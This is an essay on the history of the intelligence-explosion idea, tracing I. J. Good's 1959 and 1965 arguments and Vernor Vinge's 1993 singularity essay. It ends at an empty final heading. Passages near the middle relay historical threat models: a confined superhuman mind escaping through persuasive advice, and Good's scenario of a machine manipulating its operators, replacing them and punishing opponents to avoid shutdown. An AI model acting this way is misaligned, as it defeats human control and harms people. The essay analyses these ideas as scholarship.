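# I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and the idea of the technological singularity

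## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines until they far surpass human intelligence. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea and published the best-known argument for it in 1965. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the argument in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The singularity in the title is a point in history beyond which nobody can foresee the course of human affairs.

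Good (1916–2009) received his doctorate in mathematics from Cambridge in 1941 and went straight to Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he was the main statistician there under Alan Turing and two later team leaders, and he produced more than half the theory for using Colossus, an early electronic codebreaking computer. After the war he worked on computers at Manchester, spent eleven years in British signals intelligence, and moved to the United States in 1967. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) counts him among the founders of modern Bayesian inference, the school of statistics that treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. He took the same approach in his writing about machines, where he often assigned probabilities to his claims.

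Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Vinge, Vernor* dates his first published story to June 1965, the year of Good's paper.

### The argument of the 1965 paper

Good (1965) opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by asserting that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. He then defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It would have to surpass both the best physicist at physics and the best novelist at writing novels.

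Good then observes that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition better at this than its designers, so it could design a better machine than they did. That machine would also be ultraintelligent, so the same reasoning applies to it and to its successor. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

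Good adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd condition, because the builders expect to learn from the machine how to control it, so it must cooperate before they can make it cooperate. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers who quote the paragraph almost always leave out this condition and the opening sentence about survival. The omissions matter because Good was urging people to build the machine while admitting that they might not be able to control it.

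Good considered two objections. In a science-fiction story he had read, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself, gradually and beyond recognition, by acquiring new equipment. B. V. Bowden raised the other objection on British television in August 1962, when he said that nobody needs to build a machine with human intelligence because the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He gave no calculation for that figure, which matters to his argument because it implies that the gap between an average mind and one beyond all human minds is small.

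Good cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that the value could be positive or negative. The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant. Good described the threats to human survival only as problems created by "microbes and men"; Barrat names the nuclear arms race, war and pollution.

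The argument takes up a few pages. Most of the paper is a theory of the brain and of meaning, which Good offered as help towards designing the first ultraintelligent machine. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that a thought corresponds to a large group of neurons, an "assembly", firing together. Good added smaller groups, "subassemblies", which stay active for a while after an assembly has fired and influence which assembly fires next. On this account, a statement's meaning lies physically in the subassemblies it leaves active. Good argued that the brain stores meanings because this takes less storage than keeping every wording. If every proposition could be worded in a hundred ways, a brain that stored each wording separately would need a hundred times as much storage for the propositions and ten thousand times as much for the links between pairs of them.

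From this he inferred that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, with millions of units working in parallel and perhaps tiny radio transmitters in place of wires. It would learn through reward and punishment, much as a child does, and would need to handle ordinary language well. Until it arrived, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in close partnership. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. None of these predictions supports the explosion argument, which would be unchanged if the subassembly theory were false.

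In his conclusions, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. His prediction about the architecture was more accurate, since the field eventually came to rely on large artificial neural networks.

### How old the argument is

Good's paper was published in 1965 in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, as the university's record shows. According to a note on its first page, Good based it on talks in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963, finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964.

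Good had presented the core of the argument even earlier, in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in New York State on 17 December 1958. IBM printed the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The lecture was about the perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons with which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to show a machine forming concepts for itself. On the last page of text, Good turned to what would happen once somebody had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. People could set it to designing a better one, and Good thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He wrote that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the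 important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good's 1959 lecture already describes machines producing better machines, uses the word "explosion" and mentions the danger. It lacks the term "ultraintelligent machine" and the definition that makes the 1965 version look deductive. As a safeguard, Good wanted the machines to have the right aim in 1959, but in 1965 he asked for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it. A machine could meet either condition without meeting the other.

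In the lecture, Good also gave a reason to expect a sudden change, which is missing from the famous 1965 paragraph. He thought that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a "critical size". If so, the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because he thought it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that if a really useful artificial brain came within the next century, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1988, counting from the lecture.

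It is harder to say how much further back the idea goes. In the 1965 paper, Good's sentence about the explosion cites three of his earlier pieces: the IBM lecture, a 1962 essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence, and a 1951 book review. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), compiled a timeline of such ideas that dates the intelligence explosion to the 1959 text, after several near misses. Samuel Butler had warned in 1863 that machines would come to rule over people. Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The mathematician John von Neumann came closest, in 1949 lectures on automata, his word for abstract self-operating machines. He said that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata, but that above this size the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing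 others more complex than itself.

Good's wording ten years later is strikingly similar, but the similarity is weak evidence of influence. His lecture cites von Neumann for different work, on getting reliable behaviour from unreliable parts, and "critical size" was a stock phrase in nuclear physics at the time. Unlike the earlier writers, Good describes a closed loop in which intelligence is used to improve intelligence.

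The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) remarks in *The Singularity* that although Good was an eminent academic, his article setting out the argument was "largely unappreciated at the time".

### From better machines to an explosion

The weak point in Good's 1965 argument is the word "unquestionably". If each machine can design a better one, an endless series of improvements follows, but it need not be fast. It need not go far either. If each gain were half the size of the one before, the total would approach a ceiling without reaching it.

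To use invented numbers rather than Good's, suppose that each machine designs a successor that works twice as fast as itself, and that the first machine needs two years to do so. How quickly later generations follow then depends on whether the design work gets harder from one generation to the next.

| Work needed for each new design | Years per design | Years until a machine is about 1,000 times as fast as the first |
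|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | just under 4 |
| Doubles each time | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | 20 |
| Quadruples each time | 2, 4, 8, 16 … | 2,046 |

If the work stays the same size, the design time halves with each generation, and the total never exceeds four years, however many generations there are. In theory, the speed becomes infinite at the four-year mark. If the work doubles with each generation, it exactly cancels the gain in speed, so every generation takes two years and growth is exponential, as it was for ordinary computers for decades. If the work quadruples, each generation takes twice as long as the last. The machines still improve forever, as Good's premise requires, but too slowly for anyone living through it to call it an explosion.

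Real projects also involve delays that faster thinking does not shorten. If manufacturing the new machine adds one month to each generation, the four-year limit no longer applies even in the first case, and progress settles at one doubling a month, which would still be extraordinarily fast.

Good did not establish which case holds. His remark that double the cost would turn an ordinary mind into an ultraintelligent one suggests that he expected the difficulty to rise slowly, at least around the human level. The "critical size" in the IBM lecture suggests the same. But both are guesses about a threshold, and neither is an estimate of how hard the tenth redesign would be compared with the first. Later writers saw this as the main gap. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from Good's paragraph and treats the rate of growth as an open problem.

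### The word "singularity"

Barrat notes that Good never used the term "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero, where it has no finite value. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the term to technological change in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

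Ulam reports the remark in a single sentence of the memoir, paraphrasing the conversation without dating it or saying which of the two men chose the word "singularity". The sentence before it concerns von Neumann's fear that humanity might lose interest in science. The passage does not mention intelligent machines, although von Neumann had been lecturing on automata that build more complex automata, and Ulam describes that work elsewhere in the memoir. In this passage, human technological progress in general drives events towards the singularity.

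Ulam's memoir and Good's IBM lecture both date from 1958, but Good does not list the memoir among his references in 1959 or 1965. His argument can still lead to a singularity in the mathematical sense, because if the amount of design work stays the same, the machines' speed goes to infinity at a definite date. Vinge brought Good's argument and von Neumann's word "singularity" together in 1993. He wrote that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", whereas Vinge considered the creation of minds greater than human ones essential.

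## How Vinge's 1993 essay uses Good's argument

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for the VISION-21 symposium of 30 and 31 March 1993, which NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. He predicts in the abstract that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and adds, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He then asks whether anyone could prevent this and, if not, whether people could guide events so as to survive. He uses "superhuman intelligence" to mean any mind greater than a human one, whether it belongs to a machine, a network or an enhanced person.

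### The quotation

Vinge's block quotation contains two passages, separated by a row of dots, from distant parts of Good's 1965 paper. The first is Good's argument from the opening pages, which runs from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine to the condition that it be docile. The second is the forecast in Good's conclusions that someone would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century.

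The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the first passage in full. After the words "left far behind", Good referred readers to three of his own earlier pieces, and Vinge removed these references without marking the gap. He also ended the quotation before Good's next two sentences, which said it was curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Vinge could have used them, because shortly after the quotation he suggests that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the idea's "concrete impact". Vinge kept the condition about docility but left out the opening sentence about human survival.

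The cut at the end of the second passage matters more. Vinge ends the quotation with a full stop after "the last invention that man need make", where Good had a comma. In the text on organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good goes on to explain that the machine will lead to an intelligence explosion. He then writes, "This will transform society in an unimaginable way." Omitting the explanation does no harm, since the first passage already gives it. But the omitted sentence comes close to Vinge's own main claim, that nobody can picture the world that follows. A reader who knows Good only from Vinge's quotation would suppose that he had overlooked this. Good did notice it, but he gave it one sentence and drew nothing further from it, while Vinge built his definition of the Singularity on it. Vinge may have made the cut just to save space.

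### The "tool" objection

Vinge writes that Good "captured the essence of the runaway" in this passage but did not follow up its most disturbing consequences. He says an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's "tool", just as people are not the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge objects to Good's idea of a last invention, which implies that people would use the machine, stay in charge of it and no longer need to invent anything else. His comparison with animals is a good reason to doubt that a more intelligent creature will serve a less intelligent one by default, but it gives little reason to think such service impossible. Rabbits did not design people, whereas people would design at least the first ultraintelligent machine and could try to choose its aims, as Good had wanted in his 1959 lecture. Vinge's objection therefore needs a further argument that the designers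 could not keep control, and he offers one when he discusses confinement.

### Confinement

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book on nanotechnology, that people could confine superhuman machines with physical barriers or built-in rules, and safely examine and use their results. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge calls this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". This is a little unfair to Good, who had already included a vague safeguard by requiring that the machine be docile. Vinge thinks neither form of confinement would work.

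Vinge argues against relying on physical barriers by asking readers to imagine themselves confined to a house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free". At that ratio, a year for the prisoners is about 32 seconds for the masters, and ten years is a little over five minutes. He guesses that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years by its own clock.

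Speed helps the prisoner less than it seems from these figures. If the masters take half a minute to type a reply, the prisoner waits about a year for it, and thinking during that year gives it no new information about them. Masters who rationed their replies would have an advantage that Vinge does not consider. Still, the prisoner needs the masters to act on only one suggestion, and the machine is useless to them unless they act on some of what it suggests.

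Vinge calls a mind that differs from a human one only in being faster "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would differ in other ways too. He doubts that a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at a single human insight. He thinks most speculation about superintelligence concerns only the weak kind. If people could not contain even a weakly superhuman mind, they would presumably have no chance of containing a strongly superhuman one.

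The other form of confinement is a set of rules inside the machine's mind, like the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Vinge argues that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one. His argument allows that someone could build a safe machine, but he predicts that people competing with each other would favour the more dangerous model.

### The Meta-Golden Rule

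Vinge next considers how bad the world might be if people could neither prevent nor confine superhuman minds. He suggests that human extinction may not be the most frightening possibility. Superhuman minds might keep minds of roughly human ability as components, some of which would only process signals. With the ways people treat animals in mind, Vinge returns to Good, who he says proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule". Vinge paraphrases it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors."

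Vinge finds Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" wonderful and paradoxical, and reports that most of his friends do not believe it. Among equals, following the ordinary golden rule can benefit you because the person you treat well can return the favour. An inferior may have nothing to give back, and a superior need not care how you treated those below you, which is why Vinge finds the "game-theoretic payoff" so hard to state. He sees a weaker ground for hope in the thought that if people managed to follow the rule, that might count as some evidence that such kindness is possible in this universe. Near the end of the essay he mentions the rule again as one of the "glimmerings" of an ethics that could apply among superhuman minds.

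Vinge could not find where Good had proposed the Meta-Golden Rule, and the bibliography entry for it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* begins with "Help!" instead of a source. He clearly remembered hearing of the rule sometime in the 1960s, but his enquiries over the internet had turned up only related writing by G. Harry Stine and Andrew Haley on "metalaw", a law for dealings with extraterrestrials.

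The rule is far older than Good. In Letter 47, the Roman philosopher Seneca urges humane treatment of slaves, and Richard Gummere translates the core of his advice as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." Vinge's paraphrase differs by one word. Good may have borrowed the rule from Seneca or arrived at it himself, but without a text by Good, the attribution rests on Vinge's memory. Seneca also partly explains what a person gains by following the rule, which Vinge found hard to state. Seneca warns that fortunes change, and that a person who owns slaves today may have a master tomorrow. The warning fits Vinge's subject because Vinge expects the builders of superhuman minds to become the inferiors.

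### What Vinge added

Good's explosion starts with a machine, but Vinge gives four ways it might start. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network might "wake up" together with its users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain directly. Good's reasoning extends to all four, because any mind better than ours at designing minds could design a better one.

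Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence through close links with computers. He thought this was very likely easier than building a separate thinking machine, because people already have the abilities that AI researchers would need to work out from scratch. Among other projects, he proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and using the internet as a combined human and machine tool. Good had also expected a close partnership between people and computers, but as an interim stage before the ultraintelligent machine, whereas Vinge thought the partnership itself could become superhuman.

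Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a safer approach, but he admits that he could not show that it was. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge adds that evolution has taught people to regard competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human.

Vinge also makes a claim about speed, which Good had only suggested with the word "explosion". He says superhuman minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and supports this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection can test a design only by trying it out in the world, while people can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would outpace us by a similar margin. The analogy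 makes one large jump plausible, but it gives little reason to think that each further jump would take less time than the last.

Vinge describes how progress might stall. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware might then stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up". Vinge thought people would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

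Stent's prediction helps to explain why Vinge set aside von Neumann's use of the word "singularity", which Vinge took to mean ordinary technological progress. Vinge thought such progress would produce "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed" if there were only human minds to use it. Stent had granted that the arrival of a greater intelligence would upset his forecast. Vinge made superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity because it removes the limit that human minds set on progress.

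Vinge claims that the world after the Singularity is unknowable. He defines the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", and compares the gap between that world and ours to the gap between people and the lower animals. He says writers of hard science fiction had already met the problem as "an opaque wall across the future". He does not keep strictly to this claim, since later in the essay he describes minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate much faster than speech allows.

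Vinge thinks that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and fears it. Good had urged people to build the machine, which implied that they might choose not to. Vinge argues that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thinks people could still influence the starting conditions but, as with starting an avalanche, might not know which push was the right one.

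Finally, Vinge adds a date. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, so he gave a specific range to keep the forecast from being postponed indefinitely. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of hardware. Most participants at a workshop in August 1992 had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years (between 2002 and 2032). Vinge's range is almost the same, although he expected many false starts in developing the software.

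### Good on the dangers

The charge that Good did not pursue the disturbing consequences is largely fair to the 1965 paper, where he allowed that the machine might make people redundant but did not explain how. In a 1962 essay that Barrat quotes, however, Good expected intelligent machines to give political and economic advice, partly to make up for problems "created by their own existence". His examples were unemployment, and overpopulation once machines had eliminated disease. These problems are serious, but the machines he describes are still helping people.

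In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good went much further. He still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and he proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He argued that even if the machine had only a small chance of arriving soon, the consequences would be so large that people should already be considering them. He said he raised the subject mainly in the hope that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. lukeprog quotes the 1970 paper at length in his timeline.

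Good also answered those who thought people could simply switch off the power. He argued that the machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. It could arrange for public ridicule of its opponents as "Ludditeniks", and later imprison or execute them if necessary. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

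Good anticipated Vinge's confinement argument by twenty-three years, and his version is stronger in one respect. In both accounts, the machine gets free by giving advice that its keepers accept. Vinge's machine relies on thinking a million times faster than its keepers, while Good's needs only to be a shrewd adviser, and Good spells out the steps it might take.

In the 1970 paper, Good also discussed human extinction. He imagined a complex society of machines continuing with nobody there to take an interest in it. If machines could not be conscious, he gave such a world a utility of zero. He preferred that to societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few enjoyed luxury, because he thought their utility had been negative. Good had plainly considered the worst outcome. Of Good's work, Vinge's bibliography lists only the 1965 paper and the missing source for the Meta-Golden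 Rule, and his verdict on Good is accurate only for the work he quoted.

Good's 1982 paper on ethical machines further supports Vinge's complaint. Good wrote that after 2,500 years the problems of philosophy were nowhere near a solution, and asked whether people had to solve them before they could design an adequate ethical machine. He would not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them. This approach is circular in the same way as his 1965 condition about docility, because people would need to trust the machine's answers on ethics before they knew how to make it ethical.

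By 1998 Good had lost the hope he expressed at the start of his 1965 paper. Barrat found the evidence in a biographical note that Good wrote, in the third person, on receiving the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award. Good explained that he had written his sentence about the "survival" of man during the Cold War and now suspected the word should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Vinge had given the same reason in 1993. Good does not mention him in the lines that Barrat quotes, and having lived through the arms race, he could easily have reached the conclusion alone.

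### Three versions of the essay

Vinge's essay exists in more than one version, and the mentions of Good differ between them. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is a shortened version, apparently the one *Whole Earth Review* printed in its Winter 1993 issue. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints a text close to the shortened one, with comments Vinge added in 2003.

| Mention of Good | NASA text, 1993 | *Whole Earth Review* text, 1993 | Annotated text, 2003 |
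|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation from the 1965 paper | Yes | Yes | Yes, noting the three omitted references |
| Verdict and "tool" objection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Dose of caution" remark on Drexler | Yes | No | No |
| Meta-Golden Rule | Yes | No | Restored |
| Second mention of the rule, near the end | Yes | No | No |
| Missing source for the rule | Plea for help in the bibliography | No | Brief admission in the text |

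Good appears in the magazine text only as the author of the quotation that Vinge immediately criticises. Vinge also changed the confinement argument there. The prisoner now finds "a way to escape", and Vinge cut the "helpful advice", which was the detail closest to Good's 1970 paper. The annotated text keeps that change and still ends the quotation before Good's sentence about an unimaginable transformation.

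In 2003 Vinge added a comment that bears on Good's argument without naming him. He wrote that he had missed the strongest case against a Singularity, which is that people might build powerful enough hardware and still fail to organise it into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-joking law that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Even if hardware kept doubling at regular intervals, each doubling would add the same fixed amount, so software would improve at a steady rate and there would be no explosion. Vinge did not think this likely, and in the same set of comments he stood by his window of 2005 to 2030. He also added an endnote saying that he had gone back to Good's paper and found it even more insightful than the passage he had quoted.

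## When Vinge came to know Good's work

Vinge's 1993 essay shows that he knew Good's argument by then, but not how long he had known it. He may have got the idea from Good, or reached it alone and found Good's work later while looking for earlier statements of it. The earliest evidence is a story that Vinge began planning three years before Good's paper came out.

### "Bookworm, Run!"

Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001) that in 1962, his last year of high school, he wanted to write about the first man to have a direct link between his mind and a computer. He thought he might be the first to write about such a link, but Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" appeared that same year. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) called it the earliest story of this kind he knew. Vinge described his plot to his younger sister, who said it sounded dull except for the chimpanzee on which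 the scientists would first test the device. He decided to write the chimpanzee's story and leave the "important" one, about the man, for later.

"Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966. Its hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee whose brain works together with a distant computer. To program that computer, scientists had to connect it to the central files of the United States government, and nobody cut the connection afterwards. Norman learns everything in the files and escapes from the most secure base in the country. In under six hours he also uncovers a Soviet spy network that the Americans had missed. The Americans catch him largely by luck, after he runs too far from his computer and his mind breaks down.

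The general in charge, Pederson, then tries to stop the project. He asks the scientist who built the device which person he would give "godhood" to first. He argues that nobody could outthink a mind that is by definition smarter, so a bad choice could mean "the death or domestication of the entire human race". Then he learns that the Soviets have wired a dog to a computer and that one of their leaders plans to use the device on himself. Pederson gives up on a ban, since he has learned that no invention can really be suppressed. He thinks this one differs from earlier inventions because it means "an increased capability for invention". At the end he expects a world "unimaginably different" from his own.

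The story already contains much of the 1993 essay, including the danger of an amplified elite, the rivalry that defeats any ban and the future that nobody can picture. It lacks Good's loop, because Pederson sees that an amplified mind would invent more but does not say that it would build a better amplifier, whose user would build a better one again. The story's superhuman mind is also an enhanced animal or person, whereas Good wrote about a machine. So the story has the disturbing consequences that Vinge later said Good had not pursued, but not the step for which he quoted Good. That would be strange if Vinge had started from Good's paper.

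The dates support the same conclusion. Good had given the core of his argument in his 1958 lecture, but Vinge, then a high-school student in Michigan, is unlikely to have seen the text that IBM printed. However, only the plot of Vinge's story dates from 1962. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought the story "eventually", so Vinge could in principle have revised the ending after Good's paper appeared in 1965. He does not mention doing so, and he would have had little time.

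Vinge never wrote the story about the man. He once tried something similar, but Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story. Vinge concluded that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He had extrapolated straightforwardly from technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". By his own account, he learned from writing fiction that an author cannot work out the thoughts of a character much cleverer than himself. His later claim that the world after the Singularity is unknowable extends this practical problem.

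### Good's argument in *Playboy*

By the end of 1968, people could learn of Good's argument from a popular magazine as well as from a technical volume on computers. The British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke presented it in *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay in Playboy's December issue. He wrote that once machines became intelligent, they would rapidly improve themselves in a kind of chain reaction. Within a few generations of computers, each perhaps lasting only months, there would be a "mental explosion", and the intelligent machine would give way to the ultraintelligent one.

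Clarke then introduced Good by name as a scientist who had given the matter much thought. He reported Good's belief that civilisation's survival might depend on building such machines, and quoted his line about the last invention. He also quoted Good's warning that building one would be "playing with fire". Good added that people had played with fire before, and that it had helped to keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that when the machine arrived, "we may be the 'other animals'".

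Clarke's reply resembles Vinge's "tool" objection of 1993, which also likened people to animals. But there is no known evidence that Vinge read Clarke's essay, and the comparison with animals is an obvious one. Vinge's general had already worried about "domestication" in 1966, almost three years before the essay appeared. The essay also cannot have been Vinge's only source by 1993, because it omits Good's condition that the machine be docile, which Vinge quotes.

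Clarke's essay also quotes Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Minsky doubted that people could always compete with such machines, and left open whether people could keep control. A reader interested in computers could have met the idea of superhuman machines in the 1960s without hearing of Good.

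### The 1982 panel and the *Omni* column

Vinge said that he first used "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes his account from a 2001 interview in the magazine *Locus*. He recalled combining ideas that he "had been talking about and others had been talking about earlier", but did not say who the others were. The ideas were that if people ever built an intelligence equal to their own, things would soon be very different, and that the result would be in some sense unknowable because people would no longer supply the creative impetus.

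Vinge met the roboticist Hans Moravec at the conference. In a 2008 interview, which David Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge recalled that Moravec "already knew all this" and agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec argued that someone taking part in the change would be able to understand it. "I intend to ride that curve," he said, and he expected what was going on to be quite clear to him.

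Moravec objected that whether the future is unknowable depends on who is trying to know it. A person who stayed the same would lose track of events, but one who became more intelligent along with the machines might not. By 2008 Vinge had partly agreed. He still thought people could not understand minds greater than their own, but he allowed that this might be "a moot point" if people became smarter along the way.

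If Vinge remembered the conversation correctly, a leading roboticist had reached the same conclusion before the two men met. Vinge could therefore have picked up the idea from people around him without reading Good, although some of them may have got it from Good.

Vinge used the term "singularity" in print in a column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a page on his website, calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition that nobody could see past, which he compared to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He thought this prospect already troubled some science-fiction writers, because it prevented realistic stories about travel between the stars. He argued that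 a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Vinge used the black-hole comparison to describe a limit on prediction, not a rate of growth. In his 2005 notes, he explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regular property breaks down, and that nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, he wrote, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to predict. Good's argument is about the process that would bring people to such a point. In the column's best-known passage, which the dictionary reprints, Vinge does not describe machines designing better machines or mention Good or von Neumann.

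In any case, silence about Good would prove little about whether Vinge knew his work. Vinge (1993), in *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge*, gives the column's length as 711 words, which left hardly any room for acknowledgements. He also left Good out of a later interview, when he certainly knew the paper because he had quoted it at length two years earlier. In that interview, *Singular Visionary*, which Kelly (1995) conducted for *Wired*, Vinge gave Good's argument in brief without naming him, saying that if people made machines as smart as themselves, they would soon "make or cause to be made" machines smarter than any human.

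### Vinge's testimony about Good

Vinge's earliest known mention of Good is in his 1993 essay. The commentary he wrote for his 1987 and 1988 story collections might contain an earlier one. Good lived until 2009, but no comment by him on Vinge is known.

In the *Locus* interview, Vinge said that when NASA asked him for a talk, he wrote an essay in which he "also tried to look at precursors". By then he had been presenting the idea in public for a decade. He might have found Good's paper during that search, or gone back to a paper he already knew. Just after quoting Good in the essay, he cites "Bookworm, Run!" among the works through which recognition of the coming change spread from the 1960s to the 1980s, but he does not say that Good had influenced the story.

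Vinge was more generous in *The Collected Stories*, where he wrote that since 1993 he had come to realise "even more" that his outlook in the 1960s was simply a product of other people's ideas. He named J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who published "Man-Computer Symbiosis" in 1960; W. Ross Ashby, a British cyberneticist who wrote about amplifying intelligence in the 1950s; and Good. This is the strongest statement in favour of Good's influence, but Vinge describes a later realisation and does not say that he had read any of the three at the time. Licklider's influence is the most visible of the three in "Bookworm, Run!", where the scientist defends his device as a "human-computer symbiosis".

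Jayme Lynn Blaschke asked Vinge about the history of the idea in an interview published in 2003. Vinge talked first about the 1982 panel, then about "Bookworm, Run!", and then about Good. He said he had "discovered" that "a statistician named I.J. Good" had written a paper in the early 1960s that did "a very clear-cut job with these ideas". He did not say when he discovered it, but it must have been by 1993. The word "discovered" suggests that Good's paper was not where he first got the idea. Later in the interview he said that people who think about technical progress run into the problem "for the most part independently", and he seems to have included himself.

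In the same year Vinge wrote in his notes to the essay that he had now taken "a close look" at Good's paper. He singled out the interim partnership between people and machines, and Good's proposal that teams of people and computers play chess. Good had also suggested shuffling the pieces' starting positions, and Vinge noted that the world champion Garry Kasparov had since discussed this too.

Vinge recommended both human-computer partnership and mixed chess teams in *The Coming Technological Singularity* without crediting Good for either. He argued that letting mixed teams into tournaments could help research on intelligence amplification, as letting computers in had helped research on AI. He probably did not know in 1993 that Good had made the same suggestions. He was careful about sources elsewhere in the essay, and even asked readers to help trace the Meta-Golden Rule. Citing Good would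 also have helped him persuade researchers that human-computer teams deserved as much attention as AI. Still, Vinge took his quotation from two distant parts of Good's paper, so he had either looked at the paper or used a source that quoted both parts. Even if he had the paper, he could have copied both passages without studying the rest.

Vinge's memory of the Meta-Golden Rule is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. In 1993 he recalled hearing about Good's rule in the 1960s, which, if accurate, could mean that he had heard of Good decades before he wrote the essay. But he may have connected the rule with Good only later. Even if he heard Good's name at the time, he may not have heard about the intelligence explosion, which is a separate idea.

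### Influence or independent arrival

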